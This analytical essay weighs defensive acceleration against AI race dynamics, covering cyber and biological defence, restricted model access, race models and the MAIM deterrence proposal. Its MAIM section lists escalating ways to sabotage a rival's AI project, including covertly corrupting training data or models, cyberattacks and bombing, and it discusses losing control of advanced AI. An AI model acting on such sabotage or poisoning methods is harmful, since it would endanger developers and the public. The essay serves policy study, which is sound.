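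AI safety researchers object that if AI reaches human level in three years and far exceeds it in another three, nobody will have time to rebuild the world's defences first. Buterin takes this objection especially seriously, and would begin by making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers could contain a chip that shuts them down unless three international bodies sign an authorisation every week. Each signature would cover every machine or none, so no country could restart before its rivals. This arrangement would satisfy the fourth premise almost perfectly. But governments would have to agree to it, whereas much of the appeal of protective technology was that a state could act alone.

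Existing programmes are more modest. OpenAI's Daybreak gives defenders AI for tasks such as reviewing code and detecting intrusions, and the company also has a biodefence programme called Rosalind. A British government centre that coordinates cyber defence is testing how to use frontier models (the most capable available) on public networks. These programmes depend on a few companies' best models, which are harder to copy than an air filter.

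### When defenders need the best model

Suppose A and B each want only to protect their own networks, and that a defender needs a model at least as capable as the attacker's. AI models then create the same security dilemma as tanks, because neither side can feel safe with the second-best model, so each tries to build a more capable one first.

Some AI safety researchers believe that a defender never needs more than parity, because it can copy whatever an attacker does to gain money, computers and influence. If they are right, the outlook is more hopeful than if defenders needed a lead, since two countries can have parity but cannot both be ahead. But neither country knows exactly how good the other's secret models are. If country A's spies could be wrong by six months, A has to appear six months ahead to be sure of parity, and country B reasons the same way.

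Some defences hardly depend on AI. Stopping a lethal germ is a very different task from releasing one, and an air filter catches particles of a given size whether the virus they carry arose naturally or was designed with the most advanced AI. The objection is therefore much stronger for defences that must anticipate the attacker's ideas, such as searching for software flaws, than for defences that work without knowing the attacker's plan.

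Buterin shares part of the worry. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he doubted that AI rivals would stay close to each other in capability. In the worst case, a single discovery, such as a way to increase computing power a hundredfold, would let whoever made it find all the later improvements first. Defences designed for rivals of roughly equal capability might then be useless.

Fear of such a leap can do harm even if the leap never happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that worries about a rival gaining a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners. RAND modelled the race to artificial general intelligence as a trade-off between the advantage of moving first and dangers such as losing control of the AI. The results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

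### Why the same flaw helps both sides

A typical software flaw is a missing check. A program might reserve space for a 20-letter name but never check the name's length. If someone types 200 letters, the extra ones overwrite whatever the computer stored next to the name, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the computer runs them as commands. A programmer who finds the flaw can fix it by adding a line that rejects long names. The attacker and the programmer do the same work until they find the flaw, so an AI that is good at finding flaws is useful to both.

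Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. Somebody still has to test each patch and install it on every affected machine, and hospitals and power stations cannot always stop operating to do so.

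The speed of this last step largely determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a flawed program, and defenders have an AI that finds the flaw and publishes a patch at once. Attackers have to wait until they get an equally good model. The table shows how many organisations would still lack the patch by then if that number halves every month or every three months.

| Defenders' head start | Still exposed if the number halves every month | Still exposed if it halves every three months |
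|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10 | 992 |
| 7 months | 78 | 1,984 |
| 4 months | 625 | 3,969 |

Fast patching with a four-month lead leaves fewer organisations exposed than slow patching with a ten-month lead. A government that wants its hospitals to be safe may therefore gain more from paying for quick repairs than from getting the best model a few months earlier. Quick repairs also give rivals nothing to fear, unless they were planning to use the flaws. (Real attackers do not wait for a better model, and some will work out the flaw from the patch, so the true numbers would be worse in every row.)

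Specialists have not settled whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, and considered how AI might change each. For example, defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while attackers choose the target and the time and need to succeed only once. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes it as uncertain which side will benefit more.

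*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) suggests that attackers have the advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. This seems right for small organisations, which cannot afford a security team. A large bank with staff watching its network all night may benefit more from AI than its attackers do. AI could therefore make a country's biggest companies safer and its town councils less safe, which would make it hard to tell whether a rival had gained on that country.

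### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. The first members of this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers in September, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities.

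The companies were trying to give defenders a head start. Corsi and colleagues describe a trade-off in which restricting access makes misuse less likely but also limits the spread of defensive uses. *The dual-use gap* supports Daybreak but asks who belongs to the "us" that such programmes defend, since even the leading AI companies depend on software packages that outsiders maintain.

Part of the benefit reaches everyone, because users in Beijing and Moscow can also install the patch when Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw. The benefit is smaller for a country that relies on its own software, because members of the programme have little reason to search that software for flaws. Outsiders also cannot be sure that every flaw the model finds leads to a patch. A spy agency with access could keep some flaws secret, and other countries would see no sign of it.

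The head start is short and appears to be shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed one controls access. The open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily get round their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

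A lag of a few months can still make a large difference. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long as the best model can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 per cent as long. A government might reasonably consider that gap worth closing.

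The documented official responses are mild. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported in June that financial regulators were seeking more information about frontier AI. In the same article, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned that open models could soon match the cyber capabilities of Mythos. Later that month, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and NCSC, 2026) described the British government's tests of frontier models. The government wants evidence from real networks because evaluations in artificial environments provide only limited evidence. But AISI had already evaluated Mythos, so Britain was hardly an excluded government.

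The claim that restricted access makes excluded governments race is only an inference. GLM and DeepSeek come from Chinese companies, and a Chinese official who knew that American companies were searching the world's software with a model closed to China would have good reason to want a comparable one. But both companies were releasing models before Mythos existed, and commercial competition already gave them plenty of reason to improve. Increased state funding for Chinese cyber models, along with internal documents mentioning Glasswing, would be much stronger evidence.

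The fourth premise therefore fails, at least in principle, for AI that finds software flaws. The owner of the best model can repair its own systems first, and can also learn about flaws in its rivals' systems. Publishing patches reduces the first advantage but not the second.

### Vaccines, clean air and biological design tools

Biology seems to favour the attacker. Casey Aveggio and colleagues reached that conclusion in a 2025 RAND report, which *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises. In an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange said he thinks people can engineer germs far worse than any that have evolved. He also expects more people to attempt dangerous work as AI becomes able to carry out more of the steps without help.

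Moulange compares three responses. Controlling who can use the most dangerous tools helps but is not enough alone. Safeguards that make AI refuse dangerous requests are better than ever but probably won't hold in the long run. He considers defensive acceleration the most robust of the three and the least explored. But he also says in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* that its supporters need a more specific strategy for AI-enabled biodefence. Laboratories need that detail to decide what to build first.

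The biological defences differ greatly in how they affect other countries.

| Capability | What a rival gains when one country has it | How it could help the owner attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Fewer infected travellers, and equipment it can copy | Limits the damage if the owner's germ spreads back home |
| Masks and protective suits | Equipment it can buy or make | Protect troops and essential workers during an attack |
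| A published vaccine | The recipe, and fewer infected travellers | Very little, because the target can make it too |
| A secret vaccine | Fewer infected travellers | Protects the owner against a germ it plans to release |
| An AI design tool | Only the medicines the owner decides to share | Could help design both the germ and the vaccine |

Cleaning indoor air looks harmless, but it can also be useful to an attacker. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because most buildings filter their air and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected. As an illustration, suppose that each infected person would normally infect 2.4 others and that filters halve this to 1.2. If 60 per cent of people then halve the infections they pass on, the average falls by another 30 per cent to 0.84. Each round of infection is then smaller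 than the last, and 100 infected travellers would lead to about 625 cases in all, including their own. In a neighbouring country without these measures, the same 100 travellers could start an epidemic that reached most of the population.

Fear that a contagious weapon would spread back home is one of the main reasons for a government not to use it. A country with a reproduction number of 0.84 has much less to fear than one at 2.4, so clean air could in theory make it safer for a country to attack. That gives its neighbour a reason to catch up, which it can do by installing its own air filters, and these threaten nobody. Once both countries have filters, neither can do much harm to the other with an airborne germ. A race to install them would cost money, but it would also save lives every winter.

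This is a weakness in the fourth premise as it stands. What rivals have to build to match a capability matters more than whether they have to match it. Competing to build filters or published vaccines leaves both sides safer, but competing to build AI design tools gives each side something that can also help it design weapons.

Withholding the dangerous capabilities of such a tool is difficult. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that scientists cannot advance biology in general without also learning the facts someone would need to engineer a germ. Even an AI that always refused to work on weapons would contribute to this knowledge. The essay's example is a scientist who wants to make a germ that kills everyone it infects. Today he would fail even with the best training, because nobody understands biology well enough, but every general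 advance brings him closer to succeeding. If this is right, a government could accelerate medical AI for entirely peaceful reasons and still increase the danger its rivals have to plan for.

### One balance or many

One critic of defensive acceleration objected in 2026 that each pair of countries has two offence-defence balances, one for each possible attacker, and that each balance depends on the attacker's aim as well as the technology. On this view there is no single balance to shift, although Buterin often writes as if the world as a whole could favour defence.

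The critic imagines a country on a plain and a neighbour in the mountains. If the plains country attacks, it has to spend 3 for every 1 that the mountain country spends on defence, a ratio of 3. If the mountain country attacks, it spends only 1 for every 6, a ratio of 1/6. Multiplying the two gives the compound offence-defence balance:

3 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means both countries are comparatively better at attacking. The plains country must spend 3 to overcome one unit of the neighbour's defence but 6 to hold off one unit of the neighbour's attack. The mountain country is better at both, but its advantage is 6 to 1 in attack and only 3 to 1 in defence.

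Now the plains country builds walls along its borders, which raises the ratio for a mountain attack from 1/6 to 1. The compound balance becomes 3 × 1 = 3, and both countries are comparatively better at defending. On this border, that is the result a supporter of defensive acceleration would hope for.

But there is also a third country, on the coast, with a secret stock of contagious germ weapons. It has never used them on the plains country because the disease would spread back and it cannot afford the biodefences to protect its own people. The new walls stop people crossing the border and so solve this problem for it. The critic supposes that the compound balance between the plains and the coast falls to 1/50. Taking the geometric mean of the two conflicts gives

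√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 1/4

so the system as a whole now favours attack, although the plains country has built nothing except walls.

The example is a useful warning, but a compound balance below 1 shows only which activity suits each country better, not that attacking would be worthwhile. With equal budgets, the plains country would still lose if it invaded the mountains, where it needs to spend three times as much as the defender. The average also depends heavily on the weights, as the critic acknowledges. If the coastal conflict counted for a tenth of the total instead of half, the same figures would give about 1.8, which favours defence.

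The best reply is that the plains country chose the wrong defence against germs. Its walls keep disease from crossing the border but do nothing to slow it inside the country, so they protect the attacker and not the victims. Air filters would also have made an attack less likely to spread back to the coast, but the attack would have killed far fewer people. The coastal government would have had less to fear from using its weapons, but also much less to gain.

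*A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance* offers another reply: people facing a new kind of attack can change what they do, so the harm is often smaller than one would expect from the change in technology. The paper compares this to a rise in the price of oil. When oil goes from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics manufacturer that can use vegetable oil for $150 pays only $150. The argument works for slow changes with good substitutes, but it is less reassuring for a fast epidemic, when people may have only weeks to adjust and the main substitute for meeting others is staying at home.

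The critic does not want to abandon defensive technology and accepts that it is particularly promising in biology. When the threat is a lone terrorist, it is obvious who the attacker is, and a second balance hardly matters. The warning applies mainly to rival states, and for them the critic would put more effort into alliances and political institutions.

### AI safety research as protection

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems under control and prevent them from causing a catastrophe. It is unusual among protective technologies because the danger comes from the owner's own systems. If an AI accident could harm everyone, a rival benefits whenever the owner becomes more careful, and the owner seems to have no reason to keep the results secret.

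Ray, in *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied Jervis's two variables to AI developers, with capabilities in place of offence and safety in place of defence. The first variable becomes whether developers gain more by investing in capabilities or in safety, and the second becomes whether outsiders can tell which they are doing. Ray thinks the world is in the worst of the four possible situations, where developers gain more from capabilities and nobody can tell the difference, partly because researchers may use very similar experiments for both.

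Ray holds this view tentatively, calling the analogy weak and the comparison neat but not very valuable as strategy. One difficulty is that a developer can gain recruits, partners and public support merely by seeming to care about safety. Another is that in Jervis's theory a state's defences protect it from its rivals, while safety research protects both sides from an accident. The comparison is more useful for understanding visibility, because a developer that slows down for safety tests takes a risk if it cannot see whether its rivals are doing the same.

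### How safer technology can lead to more risk

Safety research can also backfire if developers take more risks as their systems become safer, as Peltzman thought drivers did with safer cars. This effect is called risk compensation. For example, training that makes AI systems more reliable may make companies comfortable releasing more powerful models than they otherwise would. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a race between two states.

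Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period it chooses whether to use the most powerful version of the technology it can make, use a weaker and safer version, or wait. Its knowledge may increase before the next period, and a state that reaches level 3 can use the technology with no risk of disaster. Using it before then gives the state a chance to win at once but may cause a disaster, which is worth −1 to each state. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e measures the enmity between them. In the model, e is less than 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

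In one of their examples, the leader starts at level 2, the other state (the laggard) starts at level 1, and enmity is low (e = 0.3). The safer version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. The table shows what happens as researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version. Its last column gives the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster under the least dangerous outcome that can be stable, calculated from the model.

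| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance of eventual disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait while one is ahead, and use the safer version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the safer version and the laggard waits, but both use the most powerful version if they draw level | 9% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | 17% |
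| 6% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | 6% |

Reducing the risk of each gamble from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster, because the states now gamble when they would otherwise have waited. Below 16 per cent they cannot become any more reckless, so further reductions in risk lower the chance of disaster. Even at 6 per cent, though, disaster is slightly more likely than it was at 22 per cent.

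The result depends on several conditions:

- The states must have been holding back before the improvement. If they were already using their most powerful versions at every stage, making those versions safer always helps.
- The improvement must be large enough to tempt them but too small to remove most of the danger.
- For the case in which the states are level, the authors prove the result when the safer version has a low enough risk and a middling chance of winning. Their calculations suggest that it also holds when one state is ahead.

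Friendly rivals are more likely than bitter ones to be holding back, so a modest safety improvement is more likely to lead them to take greater risks. Bitter rivals may already be taking as much risk as they can, in which case any improvement makes the race safer. Even so, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous overall.

The distance between the racers also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, the laggard gambles instead of waiting to lose, and catching up lowers the shared risk. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. A restricted release that keeps foreign developers a few months behind could therefore raise or lower the shared risk, depending on how desperate they are and how well their older models work.

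An experiment with human players supports part of this account. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that competitive pressure led participants to choose unsafe development even when they bore substantial risk themselves, and that their general appetite for risk did not explain this choice. A laboratory game has far lower stakes than a race between governments, which also have advisers and time to think. But the experiment makes it harder to dismiss the frustrated laggard as a product of the model's assumptions.

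Safety research probably only rarely increases the total danger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Dafoe and others in which racers choose how much safety to give up for performance. In that model, racers often respond to a safety discovery by taking more risk, which cancels some or all of the benefit. Danger increases only under restrictive assumptions about how the discovery works and how performance decides the winner, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The group also points out that companies that care little about safety may already be pushing performance as far as they can. Safety research would do the most good at these companies because they would have little room to take more risk.

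If these models are roughly right, researchers should hesitate before sharing a small improvement with cautious rivals, but should share a large one. Secrecy has a drawback, though, because researchers often reach large improvements through small ones. The models are also a reason to look at what the winner gains. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

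A leader could reduce the pressure to race by offering the laggard other benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can be self-enforcing, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats. It resembles Reagan's offer to Gorbachev, except that the leader can keep the technology that both sides fear. For example, a country with the best cyber model could keep the model but offer to search a rival's hospital software for flaws and deliver the patches, though the rival would have to believe that it was getting all of them.

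## Threatening a rival's AI project compared with defending against it

A country that has fallen behind in AI may not believe the leader's promises to share, and could threaten to wreck the leader's project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls deterrence based on this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is named after mutual assured destruction, the mutual vulnerability between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain lasting dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

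### How the threat works

MAIM concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would probably come from AI systems that do AI research without human involvement. In their example, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, then makes 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year.

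A rival would have two reasons to stop such a project. If the developer lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger. If the developer kept control, it could use the AI to dominate everyone else. The rival could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

1. Spy on the developer's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly corrupt the training data or the model, or make its chips fail more often.
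3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant by computer.
4. Bomb the data centre or the power plant.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, or widen the conflict.

Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they advise states to prepare more cyberattacks so that they can avoid it.

Before a state can threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects, it has to know what they are building. Hendrycks and colleagues say that for most companies, one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would give spies enough access. A state could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Each side must know that the others are ready to sabotage its projects, or it might mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

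The threshold a project must not cross is much less definite. It separates "destabilizing" projects from everyday uses such as running a chatbot, but in practice a state can expect an attack if any rival thinks its project is too risky. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds among the problems that have no tidy technical solution.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint because wrecking a huge AI project is much easier than protecting one. A government that understood this would see little point in paying for a project that others would disable before it was finished. The resulting stalemate could begin without a treaty, but they don't want it to last for decades. States would use the time to agree on ways of checking each other, and might eventually build superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and share the benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing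 how states are likely to behave, not calling for attacks.

In Snyder's terms, most of MAIM is deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the project fail, while threats against a rival's other assets are deterrence by punishment. But covert sabotage also works on a rival that has never heard of MAIM, which makes it similar to destroying missiles before launch. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. Hiding an attack helps a state slow its rival down but not deter it, because a developer that blames a bug will start again.

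### Why protecting a data centre weakens the threat

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, preserving the vulnerability that kept both superpowers cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues draw this parallel and want states to agree not to fortify AI data centres for the same reason.

They also think fortification would fail. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, enlarging the site would be prohibitively difficult. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could sabotage its construction.

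States would have little need to forbid fortification if it were hopeless. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that even a rumour of it could frighten rivals. Weak missile defences had the same effect when rival planners prepared for what those defences might become.

Their parallel with missile defence can be taken further. A fortified data centre protects machines, as interceptors at a missile silo do, but it also preserves a country's ability to finish the project its rivals fear. Its effect is therefore closer to that of a missile shield over cities, and it would weaken MAIM. Hiding a data centre or spreading the work over many sites would weaken MAIM for the same reason.

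Ordinary computer security creates a more awkward problem for MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that AI developers have enough security to keep out well-financed terrorist groups, but not the top programmes of the most capable states. That fits MAIM, which depends on foreign spies getting in. But a patch can shut out foreign spies as well as terrorists, so AI that repairs software flaws could weaken MAIM even if its owner wanted only to stop criminals.

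The RAND analyst Karl Mueller treats hardening very differently in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He asks how to prevent attacks on projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that outperforms people at a broad range of important tasks and can improve itself. His answers include hardening and concealment, because they make an attack look unlikely to succeed. The two sides disagree about hardening because it is stabilising if the main danger is an attack on the project, but destabilising if the project itself is the main danger.

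### Objections and replies

Sabotage may only delay a project. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work and a rival can attack it every six months. If each attack destroys four months of progress, the project takes 24 months. If better protection limits the damage to two months, it takes 16. The rival can stop the project permanently only if each attack destroys at least six months of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept a delay, since they hope to postpone superintelligence while states negotiate. But a government that has just lost four months of work may not want to negotiate with the rival that attacked it.

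A rival's progress may also be hard to see. In the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says that countries can estimate roughly how much computing power others have. But a country may run a data centre on another country's territory, the same chips can do many jobs, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. He doubts that anyone can tell from outside signals alone whether a data centre's work is civilian or military. He is more hopeful about combining special hardware with inspection of the software, an approach that might account for most of a country's computing power.

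Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage and inspections. They suggest that an AI inspector could read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was building a forbidden model, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They call this idea speculative. Espionage is available now, but it becomes less reliable as developers improve their security.

Vague thresholds make these uncertainties more dangerous. A laboratory might hand 30 per cent of its research to AI one year and 60 per cent the next, with no clear point at which the project became intolerable. The steps from spying to bombing describe how a rival might respond, but not what should provoke a response. Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce well-defined safety standards from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely when no such standards exist. Until states agree on thresholds,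 MAIM looks more like a pre-emptive strike. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress, so a state might attack a project that was years from success.

Any attack could also escalate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think a frightened state might gamble that it could keep a strike limited. If the attack were covert, the victim might not know whom to blame, or might blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger by making the steps of escalation clear in advance, preferring cyberattacks to bombs, and putting data centres far from cities. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they might also make a leader more willing to order one.

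Rivals might also never make the threat. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and apply it better. A government with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories rather than wreck them.

### A race in which waiting brings no safety

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a mathematical model in which fear of disaster does nothing to restrain a race. Two identical states decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. On average they receive:

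Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

- V is the value of a safe AGI, and S is the follower's share of it.
- π is the chance that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the harm each state suffers if the AGI is unsafe.
- I is the leader's cost of building it.

Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the winner's AI would dominate the loser in every field. The loser has no second strike. It also suffers the full harm D if the leader's AI goes wrong, even though it deployed nothing itself.

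When S is zero, a state prefers leading to following if πV is greater than I, because the harm D appears in both payoffs and cancels out. But it expects to gain from leading only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the gap between these two conditions the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

Suppose that the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to build.

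| Harm to each state if the AGI is unsafe | Value above which a state would rather lead than follow | Value above which leading is worthwhile in itself | Value above which the two states gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 2,512.5 | 5,012.5 |

If a safe AGI is worth 100 and the harm is 1,000, the leader loses 130 on average and the follower loses 200. Each state therefore tries to lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. In a nuclear stand-off, by contrast, a state that waits survives as long as its rival is deterred, so it has more reason to wait the more destructive a war would be.

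In Tan's model, fear of disaster can even speed up the race. If each state thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, a disaster whose harm is set at 1,000 adds 100 to the value of leading. Monitoring helps while both states are far from success, but a state that is behind and sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends penalties for unsafe deployment and a guaranteed share of the benefits for the loser. In the example, removing the incentive to lead would require giving the loser about 44 per cent of the benefits.

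Tan's model does not include sabotage, but a rough extension shows what MAIM might add. In this extension, the follower can try to disable the leader's AGI just before deployment. If the attempt succeeds, nobody gains the prize or suffers the harm, and the leader loses only the 10 it spent.

| Chance that sabotage succeeds | Leader's average result | Follower's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −130 | −200 |
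| 50% | −70 | −100 |
| 90% | −22 | −20 |

The incentive to lead disappears only when sabotage succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time. Hardening projects against sabotage would bring the race back if it cut the success rate from 90 to 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

### A race that neither side wants

Katzke and Futerman think rational states could avoid the race. For the sake of argument, they accept two beliefs held by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that on those assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner. Its rivals have good reason to attack before it finishes. A decisive advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which is when people are most likely to lose control of the AI. Whoever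 controlled the AI would also have enormous power over their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
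| This state races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if there is more than a one in nine chance that the other state will do the same, so verification can be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 12, a state would always race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

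Tan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman less than it appears. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if given the chance, so a state can only choose to lead or follow. If both states in the earlier example could reliably hold back, each would get zero, and neither would want to break the agreement and lose 130. With those payoffs, Tan's race becomes a trust dilemma. But if a safe AGI were worth 300, the leader would gain 30 on average, and each state would be tempted to cheat.

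The case for restraint therefore depends on leaders believing that even winning would be bad for them. A president confident of controlling the AI would not see a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. They predict that the United States would go ahead.

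They think an agreement would be fairly easy to check, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Checking would become harder if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites. They also think fear of war might be enough to enforce the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. The two proposals could still work together if inspections provided most of the trust and the possibility of sabotage discouraged cheating.

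### Would the loser be helpless?

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that a nuclear power that lost the race to AGI would be at the winner's mercy, because he expects it to keep its ability to retaliate. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now even the United States, with thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade North Korea or force it to disarm.

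Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Becoming much richer through AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear rival. It would also still need time to build factories and train troops before it could use new weapons.

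If Fearon is right, states have much less reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival's project. In Tan's model, the loser would keep more of what it values. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence could be militarily decisive only if it undermined nuclear retaliation, so Fearon's argument would remove the main reason for racing that they criticise.

But it removes only one of the two reasons for sabotage under MAIM. Nuclear weapons do not protect against another country losing control of its AI, and Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. Like Winter-Levy and Lalwani, he expects threatened states to build more weapons.

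### Deterrence and protection compared

Deterrence by sabotage requires far more knowledge of a rival than protection does. An air filter works even if nobody knows what is happening in a foreign laboratory, but a state that relies on MAIM has to find the laboratory, understand its work and judge how close it is to success. Protection can reassure rivals only if they can see what it is for. If they misjudge it, the usual result is extra spending, whereas a state that misjudges an AI project may attack one that threatened nobody.

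Threats are quicker to arrange than defenses. States already have spies and hackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Repairing old software in hospitals or fitting air filters in millions of buildings takes years. Very fast AI progress would make both approaches harder. If research ran at ten times its present speed, an intelligence agency that took three months to notice a project would have missed two and a half years' work at today's pace. Defenders would also have little time to prepare for whatever the project produced.

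Sabotage also carries a greater risk of escalation than defense, because carrying out the threat is itself an attack. A state may need to plant agents and malicious software in its rival's laboratories and power stations beforehand, and the rival could easily mistake these for preparations for war. Most protective measures involve neither attacks nor infiltration, although a shield that makes a first strike safer can be just as alarming.

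Reliable sabotage reduces the incentive to race by making a state less likely to win, while protection reduces it by making losing less harmful. Protection helps only with harms that defenders can block, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic, and nobody has a defence against everything a superintelligence might do. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) targets the AI project itself, but it can set off a contest between saboteurs and the engineers trying to keep them out. A developer close to success has good reason to hurry, hide its work or strengthen its defences, and a rival that notices has reason to strike sooner.
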